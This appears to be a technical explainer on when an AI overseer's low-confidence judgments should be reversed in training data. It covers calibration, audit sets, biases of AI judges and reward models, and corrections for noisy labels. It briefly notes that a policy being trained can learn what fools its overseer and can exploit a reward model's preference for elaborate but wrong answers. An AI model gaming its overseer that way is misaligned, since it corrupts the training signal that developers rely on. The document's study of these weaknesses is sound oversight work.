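# When an Overseer's Low Confidence Should Count as Evidence for the Opposite Judgment

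## What low confidence says about the opposite answer

In machine learning, an overseer judges an AI system's outputs during training. It can be a person, another AI model, or a test suite that runs a program and reports a pass or a failure. Training makes the system more likely to produce what the overseer approves and less likely to produce what it rejects. Overseers make mistakes, and they are often unsure. Low confidence in a judgment can justify concluding that the opposite judgment is probably right and training on that one instead, but only under certain conditions, which low confidence alone rarely meets.

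A judgment can enter training as a label, which marks a single output as good or bad; as a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with the better one labelled; or as a reward, which is a number that grades one output. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual ways to train on pairs. In one, a reward model learns from the pairs to score responses, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy (the model in training, seen as a rule for producing outputs) towards responses with high scores. In the other, direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy trains directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model.

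Developers now use AI judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare outputs, for much of the judging. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes them as a common source of rewards in alignment training and notes that current practice treats all their judgments, including guesses, as equally reliable.

### Three meanings of low confidence

Confidence is the probability that a judgment is correct. People use "low confidence" to mean three different things: a low probability that an output is good, a near-even split between two answers, and an abstention.

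Suppose an overseer reads a proof and puts the probability that it is valid at 10%. The overseer has low confidence in the proof but high confidence in its judgment, since it is 90% sure that the proof is invalid. It has already given the negative verdict, so there is nothing to reverse. Anyone who stores the 10% in a column headed "confidence" and later flips every row below 50% will turn a confident rejection into an approval.

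An overseer that gives response A a 52% chance of being better than response B has almost no preference, but it still leans slightly towards A, so its low confidence is no reason to prefer B. Some measures of uncertainty don't record the direction of that lean. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has an AI judge compare each pair of responses twice, once in each order, then averages the two preference probabilities and converts the average into entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at an even split. The averaging cancels any bias towards whichever response comes first, so a judge that gives the first response 90% in both orders ends up at 50%. But entropy is the same for 30% as for 70%, so a high value shows that the judge is undecided, not which response it leans towards.

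When an overseer abstains, it gives no verdict to reverse, so a pipeline that counts missing verdicts as "bad" creates judgments that no overseer made. Badshah and colleagues use their entropy score to decide when the judge should abstain, and they set the threshold to keep the error rate among the remaining verdicts within a limit the user picks. With the limit at 10%, the observed rate was 9.7 to 9.9%. Verdicts can also be missing for reasons unrelated to doubt. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, a study of panels of AI judges and reward models, Li (2026) records a missing verdict whenever the software fails to extract one from a judge's reply, codes it separately, and leaves it out of the tally.

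The source of the number also matters. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three sources of confidence in language models: the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A computed 60% is therefore a different quantity from a stated 60%, and both differ from a measured 60%, which is the share of such judgments found correct when checked.

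### Calibration and the 50% floor

An overseer is calibrated if its confidence matches its measured accuracy, so that its judgments at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is a property of a set of judgments. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model which always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

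Suppose a question has exactly two answers, A and B, one of which is right. The overseer gives A the probability p and B the probability 1 − p, and names whichever is more likely. Its confidence in the named answer is the larger of p and 1 − p, which cannot be less than ½ because the two add up to 1. Li computes confidence in this way. If the overseer is also calibrated, the answer it names is right at least half the time at every level of confidence. For example, keeping 100 judgments made at 55% confidence gives about 55 right labels, while reversing them gives about 45. At exactly 50%, the judgment gives no information about which answer is right, and reversing it changes nothing on average. A calibrated overseer's low confidence is therefore never evidence for the other answer when there are only two.

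Reversing an overseer's judgment can help only if the judgments to which it gives 55% confidence are right less than half the time. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can’t Believe I’m Stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty, which does not track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. Learning that a faculty is anti-reliable calls for a very different response from learning that it is unreliable. Li quantifies the difference in an idealised model where judges vote independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and everyone knows each judge's accuracy a. The best way to combine the votes gives each judge the weight log(a/(1 − a)). A judge with 70% accuracy gets +0.85, one with 50% gets zero, and one with 30% gets −0.85, so the tally counts the last judge's vote for the other side. The 30% judge is as informative as the 70% judge, because being wrong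 that often on two-way questions takes information.

Most poor judges lack that sort of information. The philosophy paper *You can always discredit one true story by setting up ten others*, about beliefs that disreputable people hold, argues that unreliable people often form beliefs without regard to the evidence, so moving in the opposite direction rarely leads to the truth. A page on the forum LessWrong, *reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, makes the same point with true-or-false questions, where random answers are right half the time and negating them doesn't improve accuracy.

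People find it hard to accept that an ignorant person's answer is not evidence for the opposite answer. Vaz and Mata (2022), in *Failing to ignore the ignorant*, gave 101 participants twenty difficult history questions with two options each. Each question came with an earlier participant's answer, and the instructions described that participant as either an expert in history or completely ignorant of it. Participants chose the expert's answer 8.07 times out of 10. They chose the ignorant person's answer 4.41 times, significantly below the 5 expected if they had ignored it. In another of the studies, students predicted that an ignorant person would get 2.75 out of ten two-option questions right, although guessing would average 5. Someone who designs a training pipeline may well be similarly tempted to flip a label given with low confidence.

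Vaz and Mata allow an exception for trick questions with an appealing wrong answer, where it might be a good strategy to choose the opposite of what an ignorant person chose. Errors on these questions share a cause, the appealing wrong answer, which can push accuracy below one half.

Calibration can't be assumed either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. *Calibrating LLM Judges* describes AI judges as overconfident. Overconfidence alone does not justify reversing a judge's verdicts. If a judge reports 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time, reversing its verdicts would make them right only 30% of the time. But when a judge is not calibrated, the answer it favors can be the better one less than half the time. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look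 Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), response A won only 46% of the pairs in which an AI judge had given it about a 69% chance. High confidence does not guarantee accuracy either, since *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports nearly equal confidence on right and wrong verdicts. To find out whether a group of judgments is right more than half the time, someone has to compare a sample with a more trustworthy source. Such a sample, which is kept out of training, is called an audit set.

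### Ten possible answers

With more than two possible answers, the most likely one can have a probability below 50%. With ten, it can be as low as 10%, so a perfectly calibrated overseer can name an answer that is probably wrong. Suppose it names A with 20% confidence. Then "not A" is 80% likely to be true, but it doesn't identify which of the other nine answers is right. Those nine share the 80%, an average of 8.9% each, so A is still the best single guess and more than twice as likely as the average alternative. No alternative can be above 20%, or the overseer would have named it. At most four others could tie with A, which would leave the remaining five with no chance.

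A trainer who replaces label A with a random pick from the other nine gets the right label 8.9% of the time, down from 20%. Even knowing for certain that A is wrong would raise that figure only to 11.1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives a similar medical example. When antibiotics fail against an infection of unknown origin, the failure is evidence against a bacterial cause and lends some support to several viral diagnoses, without showing which one is right.

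Whether a task has two answers or many depends on what the overseer has to decide. A maths problem may have countless possible answers, while the question "is this solution correct?" has two. In such a case, the effect of reversing the overseer's judgment depends on the direction. Changing "incorrect" to "correct" gives the policy a definite answer to imitate, but changing "correct" to "incorrect" only marks one of countless possible answers as bad.

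### A probable error can still be good evidence

Even with a two-way label, "the opposite is more probable" and "the verdict is evidence for the opposite" are separate statements. Rudolf Carnap distinguished two senses in which evidence can confirm a hypothesis. In the first, which he called firmness, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis is more likely true than false given the evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the second, increase in firmness, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* (2022) uses the second sense.

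The two senses come apart when good outputs are rare. Suppose that 10% of a policy's outputs are good, and that the overseer approves 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 outputs:

| Verdict | Good outputs | Bad outputs | Total | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80 | 270 | 350 | 23% |
| Rejected | 20 | 630 | 650 | 3% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

An approved output is good only 23% of the time, so any given approval is probably an error. Yet before the verdict the output had a 10% chance of being good, and the approval more than doubled it. The likelihood ratio captures this second fact. It is how much more often the overseer gives a verdict when the verdict is true than when it is false, which for approvals is 80% / 30% = 2.67. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the verdict are the odds before it times this ratio:

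1/9 × 2.67 = 0.296, and 0.296 / (1 + 0.296) = 23%.

A verdict is evidence for its conclusion if its likelihood ratio is above 1, evidence for the opposite if the ratio is below 1, and not evidence either way if the ratio is exactly 1. The approvals here are decent evidence that an output is good, even though most approved outputs are bad.

Reversing every approval because 77% of them are wrong makes the labels more accurate but useless for learning what separates good outputs from bad ones. Before the reversal, 80 approvals and 630 rejections were correct, an accuracy of 71%. Afterward, all 1,000 labels are "bad" and 900 of them are correct, an accuracy of 90%. An engineer who tracked only accuracy would count this as a success. But the original labels, despite their errors, divided the outputs into a group that was 23% good and a group that was 3% good, and the reversal erases that distinction.

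None of this contradicts the 50% floor, because the overseer in the example does not name the likelier of two answers. If it did, and were calibrated, it would call all 1,000 outputs bad, with 77% confidence for the 350 and 97% for the 650. Every label would be the same, so only the confidence would carry information. A trainer would keep that information by using the probabilities of being good, 0.23 and 0.03, and lose all of it by rounding them to labels.

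The share of good outputs also changes as training goes on, which changes how likely a verdict is to be right even if the overseer stays the same. Once half of the outputs are good, this overseer's approvals are right 73% of the time. Once 90% are good, 72% of its rejections are wrong. A rule that reverses any type of verdict more likely wrong than right would reverse all approvals when less than 27% of outputs are good, all rejections when more than 78% are good, and nothing in between.

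Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, address the same problem for benchmark scores. The judge in their running example approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Its raw approval rate overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the figure is higher. In their simulations, methods that assume a verdict is as likely to be right in the test as in the checked sample become biased when the share of correct answers differs between the two. A correction that takes only the judge's two approval rates from the sample stays unbiased. An audit should therefore measure how often the overseer approves good outputs and, separately, how often it approves bad ones, rather than only the share of approvals that were right. Lee and colleagues assume that the two rates stay constant, but a policy that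 learns what fools the overseer could change them.

If the rates are swapped, so that the overseer approves 30% of good outputs and 80% of bad ones, the difference between them, known as Youden's index, becomes negative, and the likelihood ratio of an approval is 0.375. Among 1,000 outputs, again with 10% good, an approved output is good 4% of the time and a rejected one 28% of the time. Reversing every verdict raises accuracy from 21% to 79%, and the labels still divide the outputs into a better and a worse group. An overseer with rates like these should have its verdicts reversed, and it can be identified without using its confidence.

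The two senses of confirmation coincide for preference pairs. If a script shuffles the order of the two responses, "the first one is better" is true half the time before anyone judges. The prior odds are therefore 1 and the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, so a verdict is more likely false than true exactly when the ratio is below 1. This makes the case for reversal clearest for pairs. The argument does not apply unchanged to approve-or-reject labels, because good outputs may be rare or common and the prior odds may not be 1.

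### What training can do with an unsure judgment

A trainer can keep an unsure label, weaken it, drop it or reverse it, or can mark the judged output as wrong. Keeping the label is reasonable if the doubt is mild and the verdicts are still informative. To weaken it, the trainer gives it less weight or replaces it with a probability such as 0.6. Dropping suits even splits, and it is the natural treatment of abstentions, at the price of some data. Reversal replaces a two-way label by its opposite and needs a likelihood ratio below 1, which in practice means evidence from an audit set. (If one kind of error costs more than the other, the best choice can shift.)

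An overseer's label can be kept, weakened, dropped or reversed by changing the weight of its training update. Xu and colleagues estimate a flip rate ε for each preference pair, the probability that its label is reversed, and adjust the DPO update accordingly. When the policy does not yet prefer either response, their formula gives the update a weight of ½(1 − 2ε). The weight is 0.5 at ε = 0, as in ordinary DPO, 0.3 at ε = 0.2, and zero at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.8 it is −0.3, so training favours the response labelled "worse".

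Marking an output as wrong falls outside that scale. The trainer attaches a negative label, which rules out an answer without naming the right one, and training makes the judged output less likely. When there are only two possible answers, ruling one out amounts to choosing the other. With ten, the label commits the trainer to much less, and an overseer's 20% confidence in A supports only "not A" as the opposite judgment.

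## Measuring whether unsure judgments are worse than chance

To justify reversing a group of judgments, an auditor has to show that fewer than half of them are right. The auditor gives every judgment a confidence score, checks a random sample against a more trustworthy source, sorts the sample into groups by confidence, and computes each group's accuracy with a margin of error. If a group looks worse than chance, the auditor repeats the check on fresh judgments. For approve-or-reject labels, the auditor computes each group's approval rates for good outputs and for bad outputs instead of its accuracy.

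### Obtaining a confidence score

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare three ways to get a confidence score from an AI judge. The judge can state a number along with its verdict. The auditor can read the probabilities the model assigned to the answers "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1. The auditor can also ask the same question ten times with some randomness in the replies, take the majority verdict, and use the share of replies that agree with it as the score. *Calibrating LLM Judges* adds a probe, a small linear model that uses the judge's internal activations at the end of its reply to predict whether the verdict is correct. Training the probe requires access to these activations and, in that study, thousands of judgments with known right answers.

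No method of estimating a judge's confidence is best everywhere. *Calibrating LLM Judges* reports the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a judge built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On questions with checkable answers, the gap was 13 points for stated confidence, 21 for repeated samples and 2.5 for the probe. The probe also needed about a tenth as much computation as repeated sampling. On an easier benchmark, where the judge was usually right, the probe's confidence estimates were too low, and its gap was 6.7 points, compared with 4.5 for stated confidence.

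The choice of confidence measure often depends on what the model's provider makes available. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which proprietary models return token probabilities, the probabilities a model gives to the pieces of text it writes. Anthropic's Claude models never have, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. For many judges, an auditor can therefore use only stated confidence or repeated samples. Stated confidence also depends on the prompt. When Hsiao added a warning that the judge had been overconfident in past evaluations, the calibration error of five recent models fell by 3.6 points on average. An audit's results therefore apply only to the model version and prompt tested.

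To tell whether any judgments are worse than chance, the auditor needs the accuracy of each group of judgments. Even a large calibration error doesn't show this. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4o's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 39 points on average on 350 hard pairs, but a judge can have a gap of that size whether it is right more or less than half the time.

### Drawing the audit set

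The sample should come at random from the judgments the trainer intends to use, because easy examples make a judge look better than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, when both responses were of similar quality, a judge's preferences matched the reference on 67.6% of the pairs it didn't score as ties. Adding pairs in which one response was deliberately bad raised the figure to 88.2%, although the judge was no better at the similar pairs. An audit on the mixed set could easily miss a group of similar pairs on which the judge is usually wrong.

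Checking only the judgments with the lowest confidence can miss a group that is worse than chance elsewhere on the scale. When the same study chose which prompts to check by how close the judge's top scores were, its estimate of the judge's usefulness was less precise than with random choice. The variance was 20% higher when a quarter of the prompts were checked and twice as high when half were. If some confidence groups are rare, the auditor can randomly draw a fixed number of judgments from each group.

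The reference can be an answer key, a good set of unit tests or a panel of human experts. It will make some mistakes of its own. If it errs on a share e of the pairs, independently of the overseer, then an overseer with true accuracy a will appear to have an accuracy of

½ + (a − ½)(1 − 2e).

With e = 10%, an overseer that is right 30% of the time appears to be right 34% of the time. Mistakes of this kind move the measured accuracy towards 50% but never past it, so they can hide that a group is worse than chance but can't make a group look worse than chance when it isn't.

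A second AI judge is a much weaker reference because its mistakes are not independent of the first judge's. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that grade work against a rubric, or list of criteria, and return only probabilities for the permitted grades. They collected each model's 84 most confident errors on criteria with several levels, using human ratings as the reference, and looked up the grades that three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had given to the same items. The three models repeated Jev's wrong grade in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), where independent errors would have produced about 50%. They repeated the Decider's in 218 of 252 (87%), against an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's wrong grade in 95% of verdicts and the Decider's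 in 80%.

Some of these errors may be the fault of the labels. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they disagreed among themselves on 62 of those. But an auditor who used the three language models as the reference would still have marked nearly all of Jev's confident errors as correct. Suppose that a judge is right 30% of the time, and that the reference agrees with all its correct verdicts and repeats 96% of its errors. The audit would report an accuracy of 97% for a judge whose verdicts ought to be reversed. (The same problem arises when GPT-4 serves as the check on an ensemble of reward models.)

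### How many judgments to check

If an auditor checks n judgments and finds a share p of them correct, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 50 pairs at 46% measured accuracy, the margin of error is 14 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 60%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 384 pairs, and even a 5-point margin is too wide to distinguish 46% from 50%.

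| True accuracy of the group | Pairs for a margin that just reaches 50% | Pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 597 | 1,224 |
| 40% | 93 | 194 |
| 30% | 21 | 47 |

The last column is the one to use for planning, because an audit of 597 pairs would miss a true accuracy of 46% about half the time. The measured accuracy is as likely to land above the true one as below it. These numbers are for each confidence group, so an auditor with ten groups needs ten times as many pairs.

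They also assume that the pairs are independent. Several pairs from one prompt usually are not, because a judge that misunderstands the prompt may get them all wrong. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* deals with this by resampling whole prompts. It draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the result. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

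Testing many groups produces false alarms. If ten groups all had a true accuracy of exactly 50%, the chance that at least one would measure significantly below 50% is about 22%. The group with the lowest measured accuracy is also likely to have scored low partly by chance, so its true accuracy is probably higher. The auditor therefore has to fix the suspicious group's boundaries in advance, then draw new judgments from it and test it again. The same study did a similar check on its finding that wide stated error ranges mark the prompts where a better judge would help most. The correlation was 0.25 in 350 prompts and 0.31 in 150 held-out prompts.

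### A worked example with 490 pairs

In the study's calibration table, response A won only 46% of the pairs in which a judge had given it a 69% chance. The table covers 490 pairs and two kinds of confidence. The author asked the judge for the probability that A was better, and separately computed a confidence from the token probabilities of "A" and "B".

| Range of the probability for A | Asked: average | Asked: A won | Token: average | Token: A won |
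|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average gap between the probabilities and the results was 12 points for the stated numbers and 27 points for the token probabilities, most of which were close to 0 or 1.

In the lower two rows the judge favoured A, so its accuracy is the share of pairs that A won. In the upper two rows it favoured B, so its accuracy is the share that A did not win, if no pairs were tied. The middle row mixes verdicts for A with verdicts for B, so A's share of the wins there does not give the judge's accuracy on its least confident judgments. An auditor should group verdicts by the judge's confidence in the answer it chose, and keep verdicts for the first response separate from verdicts for the second.

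The 46% could easily be below 50% by chance. The paper gives no counts for the groups, but there were only 490 pairs. Even if all of them had been in this group, the 95% interval would run from 41.6% to 50.4%. If the group held a fifth of them, the interval would run from 36% to 56%. Across this and the neighbouring rows, A's share of the wins rises from 12% to 41% to 53%, dips to 46% and then jumps to 76%, and small samples often produce dips like that.

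Ties could also explain this result. The paper does not say how the table treats pairs with equal reference scores, and in its main benchmark 16% of comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties. If this group had the same share of ties and the table counted them as pairs that A did not win, A won 46% of the pairs and B won 38%. The judge would then have been right in 55% of the pairs that had a winner.

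The token probabilities give more reason to suspect judgments worse than chance. When a response's probability was about 69%, it won only 36% of the time if it was A, and at most 43% if it was B. A group with a 36% win rate needs about 46 pairs before its confidence interval excludes 50%, and these groups may well have been smaller than that, because most of the 490 pairs were in the two outer groups. A second audit of about 100 fresh pairs per group would be worthwhile, and until then these results don't justify reversing labels.

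### When judges can't decide

Other studies suggest that an unsure judge is more often undecided than wrong. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, four small open models chose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, with human grades as the reference. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. A pair counted as a tie if the model chose a different passage when the order changed. Ties made up 24% to 45% of the pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. The models chose the worse passage in both orders in only 4% to 10% of pairs, and when they chose the same passage both times, they were right 85% to 93% of the time.

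Reversing the ties would not improve accuracy, because a verdict from a single random order is right exactly half the time. Reversing the consistent verdicts would cut their accuracy to between 7% and 15%.

The models' own confidence would not have revealed the ties. On about 75% of them, the token probability of the chosen answer was above 95% in both orders, even though the two answers contradicted each other. Swapping the order is a simple test that needs no confidence score, but it changes what "accuracy" means. With ties counted as failures, one model's accuracy was 50.6%, about what guessing would produce, although it chose the wrong passage only 4% of the time. Readers need to know how a study counted ties before they conclude from an accuracy near or below 50% that the judge is worse than chance.

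Apparent doubt can also come from a coarse scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored responses one at a time from 0 to 100 and gave both responses in a pair the same score 60% of the time. GPT-5 then compared the responses directly. On the 3,662 equal-scored pairs where the reference favoured one response, it picked a winner 98% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Accuracy was 66% even where the reference scores were close. A trainer who assumed from equal scores that the judge couldn't tell the responses apart would have discarded much of the information that direct comparison recovered.

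### Errors with a known cause

The clearest evidence of judges doing worse than chance comes from work on style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models prefer a correct response to a subtly wrong one. For each of 1,327 prompts, GPT-4o rewrote a correct and an incorrect response so that each had a short version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. A comparison is Easy when the correct response has the more elaborate style, Normal when the styles match, and Hard when the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

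In one of their examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a response that correctly described the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same response with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". When the wrong response continued with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66.

The reward model with the highest overall score in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 89.0% of Easy comparisons, 74.7% of Normal ones and 46.6% of Hard ones. Its Hard accuracy was much lower in maths (28.4%) and code (30.7%). Sampling error can't explain these two results, because the margins of error are about 4 points for maths and 6 for code even if each prompt counts only once.

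Newer reward models still have the problem unless their developers work to remove it. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, trained nine reward models on about 40,000 human preference pairs, and the models scored between 21% and 44% on Hard. The lowest score came from a new design that raised its base model's overall accuracy from 58.0% to 59.8% but lowered its Hard accuracy from 34.7% to 21.1%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, got 42.4% from a standard reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They then reweighted the training pairs by their estimated effect on the benchmark results and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose to 56.6%, but Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. They say the reward models most resistant to style were trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs. Ordinary training data is part of the cause, since the longer response is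 preferred 56% to 63% of the time, according to figures they cite.

A trainer can't simply reverse a reward model's verdict whenever it picks the more elaborate response, because nobody can tell that a comparison is Hard without already knowing which response is correct. The trainer sees only that the model picked the elaborate response. This happens in 89.0% of Easy comparisons, where the choice is right, and in 53.4% of Hard ones, where it is wrong. If Easy and Hard comparisons are equally common, such a verdict is right 89.0 / (89.0 + 53.4) = 62.5% of the time. It would be right less than half the time only if the Easy and Hard accuracies added up to less than 100%. Their sum is above 100% for all twenty reward models in Liu and colleagues' main results and for all nine that Miao and colleagues trained.

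A particular trainer's data could contain more wrong elaborate responses, for instance because the policy has learned to pad its answers. For the Skywork model, verdicts for the elaborate response would be wrong more often than right if that response were correct in fewer than 37.5% of pairs. But reversing these verdicts, while keeping those for the plainer response, would make the plainer response win every pair whose styles differ. The policy would then learn from the labels to write plainly, whatever the content.

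A known cause of error is a better guide than low confidence to which judgments could be reversed. Sorting judgments by confidence has yielded a doubtful accuracy of 46% and many ties, while sorting by style has yielded accuracies near 30%. An auditor can confirm that an accuracy of 30% is below chance by checking about 50 pairs, but confirming 46% would take more than 1,200. The cause also suggests which visible features to group by, such as the subject, the difference in length and the response that the judge preferred. If a group is right less than half the time in the audit and again in fresh data, its labels are candidates for reversal. Knowing the cause can also make reversal unnecessary. The Skywork model was right on 74.7% of comparisons with matching styles, so rewriting both responses in one style before judging them may work better than reversing its verdicts afterwards.

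## Choosing between keeping, dropping, softening and reversing a two-way label

An audit that measures the accuracy of a group of labels also gives its flip rate ε, the share of labels that are the reverse of the truth. Suppose that response A is better than response B in a share p of pairs of a certain kind. The overseer's label names A if A is better and the label is right, or if B is better and the label is wrong. These cases have probabilities (1 − ε)p and ε(1 − p), so the label names A with probability

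(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

If A is the better response in a fraction p of pairs and labels are flipped at rate ε, the share of labels favouring A is ½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2ε). When p is 0.9, 74% of labels favour A at ε = 0.2 and 26% do at ε = 0.8. At ε = 0.5, half of them favour A whatever p is. Above 0.5, most labels favour the wrong response, and reversing all of them turns a flip rate of 0.8 into one of 0.2.

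The labels alone don't reveal the flip rate, ε. If 74% of the labels favor A, then A is better in 90% of the pairs if ε = 0.2, in 74% if ε = 0, and in 10% if ε = 0.8. Only the last case calls for reversing the labels, and identifying it requires an audit or an assumption about the flip rate.

Researchers usually assume that ε is below one half for a dataset as a whole. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-tolerant way to train on preference pairs, cites studies that found 20% to 40% of preference labels to be incorrect or ambiguous. At these rates, reversing every label in a dataset would add more errors than it fixed, but a group of labels within the dataset could still be wrong more often than right.

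### A thousand labels

Suppose an overseer labels 1,000 pairs. It is sure about 800 of them, and those labels are 90% accurate. It is unsure about the other 200. If the unsure labels are 55% accurate, keeping them gives 830 correct labels in total, and reversing them gives 810. If they are 30% accurate, keeping them gives 780 and reversing them gives 860. In both cases, dropping them leaves 800 labels that are 90% accurate.

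A comparison of the four options should consider how many labels are left as well as how accurate they are. On accuracy alone, dropping always wins, because removing the worst labels always raises the average. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) estimates that training on labels with flip rate ε takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as training on clean ones. By that rule, 1,000 labels at 83% accuracy (ε = 0.17) are worth about 1,000 × 0.66² = 436 clean labels.

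| Treatment of the 200 unsure labels | Accuracy if they are 55% right | Worth in clean labels | Accuracy if they are 30% right | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 83% | 436 | 78% | 314 |
| Reverse | 81% | 384 | 86% | 518 |
| Drop | 90% of 800 | 512 | 90% of 800 | 512 |
| Weight by 1 − 2ε | – | 514 | – | 544 |

The last row weights each group in proportion to 1 − 2ε. Labels that are 55% accurate get an eighth of the weight of the confident labels and add the equivalent of two clean labels, so a trainer loses almost nothing by dropping them. Labels that are 30% accurate are reversed, because their weight is negative, and count half as much as the confident labels. They add the equivalent of 32 clean labels.

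Reversing the 30%-accurate labels at full strength is barely better than dropping them, because the reversed labels are only 70% accurate but count as much as the 90%-accurate ones. In this example, reversing at full strength beats dropping only if the unsure labels are right less than 31% of the time, and keeping them at full strength beats dropping only if they are right more than 69% of the time.

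Reversing the unsure labels at half strength is also safer if the audit was wrong. If they turn out to be 40% accurate instead of 30%, reversing them at full strength leaves the equivalent of 462 clean labels, while reversing them at half strength leaves 512, the same as dropping them.

These figures assume that the unsure pairs resemble the others. If the unsure pairs are the only ones on some subject, dropping them leaves the policy with no training on that subject.

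### Correcting the loss for known flip rates

A trainer who knows the flip rate can also correct for it in the loss, the penalty that training reduces. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), take the loss on the given label, subtract a share of the loss on the opposite label, and scale up the result. If labels of both kinds flip at the same rate ε, the corrected loss is

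[(1 − ε) × loss on the given label − ε × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2 this is 1.33 times the loss on the given label minus 0.33 times the loss on the opposite one.

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that clean labels would have given. Let L be the loss on the true answer and M the loss on the wrong one. Before dividing by 1 − 2ε, a correct label gives (1 − ε)L − εM, with probability 1 − ε, and a flipped label gives (1 − ε)M − εL, with probability ε. The M terms cancel in the average, leaving (1 − 2ε)L, so dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L.

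When the flip rate ε is close to 0.5, the corrected losses on individual examples can become very large. At ε = 0.45, the formula multiplies the loss for the given label by 5.5 and the loss for the opposite label by −4.5. Suppose the model gives the true answer a probability of 90%, for which the usual logarithmic loss is 0.105. The corrected loss is then −9.8 if the label is right and 12.2 if it is flipped. The expected loss is still 0.105, but it takes a great many examples for the observed average to get close to that. At ε = 0.49 the multipliers are 25.5 and −24.5, so a small error in the estimated flip rate also has a large effect. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero.

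Natarajan and colleagues assume that labels are right more often than not, but the correction also works when the error rate ε is above one half. At ε = 0.8, the formula gives 1.33 times the loss on the opposite label minus 0.33 times the loss on the given one. Reversing the label and setting ε = 0.2 gives the same result, so the label doesn't need to be reversed separately.

Approve-or-reject labels usually have two different flip rates: the share of good outputs the overseer rejects and the share of bad outputs it approves. The divisor is then 1 minus the sum of the two rates, which is Youden's index.

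Unequal error rates also distort ordinary training. Suppose an overseer rejects 30% of good outputs and approves 10% of bad ones. A classifier that learns to predict the overseer's labels will approve an output only if it is more than 67% likely to be good, when the threshold should be 50%. Natarajan and colleagues prove that weighting the examples can correct the threshold, here with weights of 0.6 for approved examples and 0.4 for rejected ones. If the two error rates are equal and below one half, the threshold stays at 50%, so a trainer with plenty of data who needs only yes-or-no decisions can keep the labels as they are.

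Their experiments also show how little a classifier can learn from labels that are flipped nearly half the time. With 20% of labels flipped, the corrected loss roughly matched or beat the best rival methods on most of six small benchmark datasets. With 40% flipped, its accuracy on four of the six was within about three points of what a classifier would get by always choosing the more common class, and on two of those four it was lower. On the heart disease dataset, accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and the more common class makes up 56% of the examples. Misstating the flip rates by 0.1 to 0.4 usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

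### Learning from approved outputs alone

These corrections need labels of both kinds, but a pipeline may store only the outputs that the overseer approved. Ishida, Niu and Sugiyama (2018), in *Binary Classification from Positive-Confidence Data*, train a classifier on positive examples alone. Each example has a confidence r, the probability that an example with the same features is positive. The example counts once as a positive and (1 − r)/r times as a negative. The negative weight is 0.11 at r = 0.9, 1 at r = 0.5 and 4 at r = 0.2.

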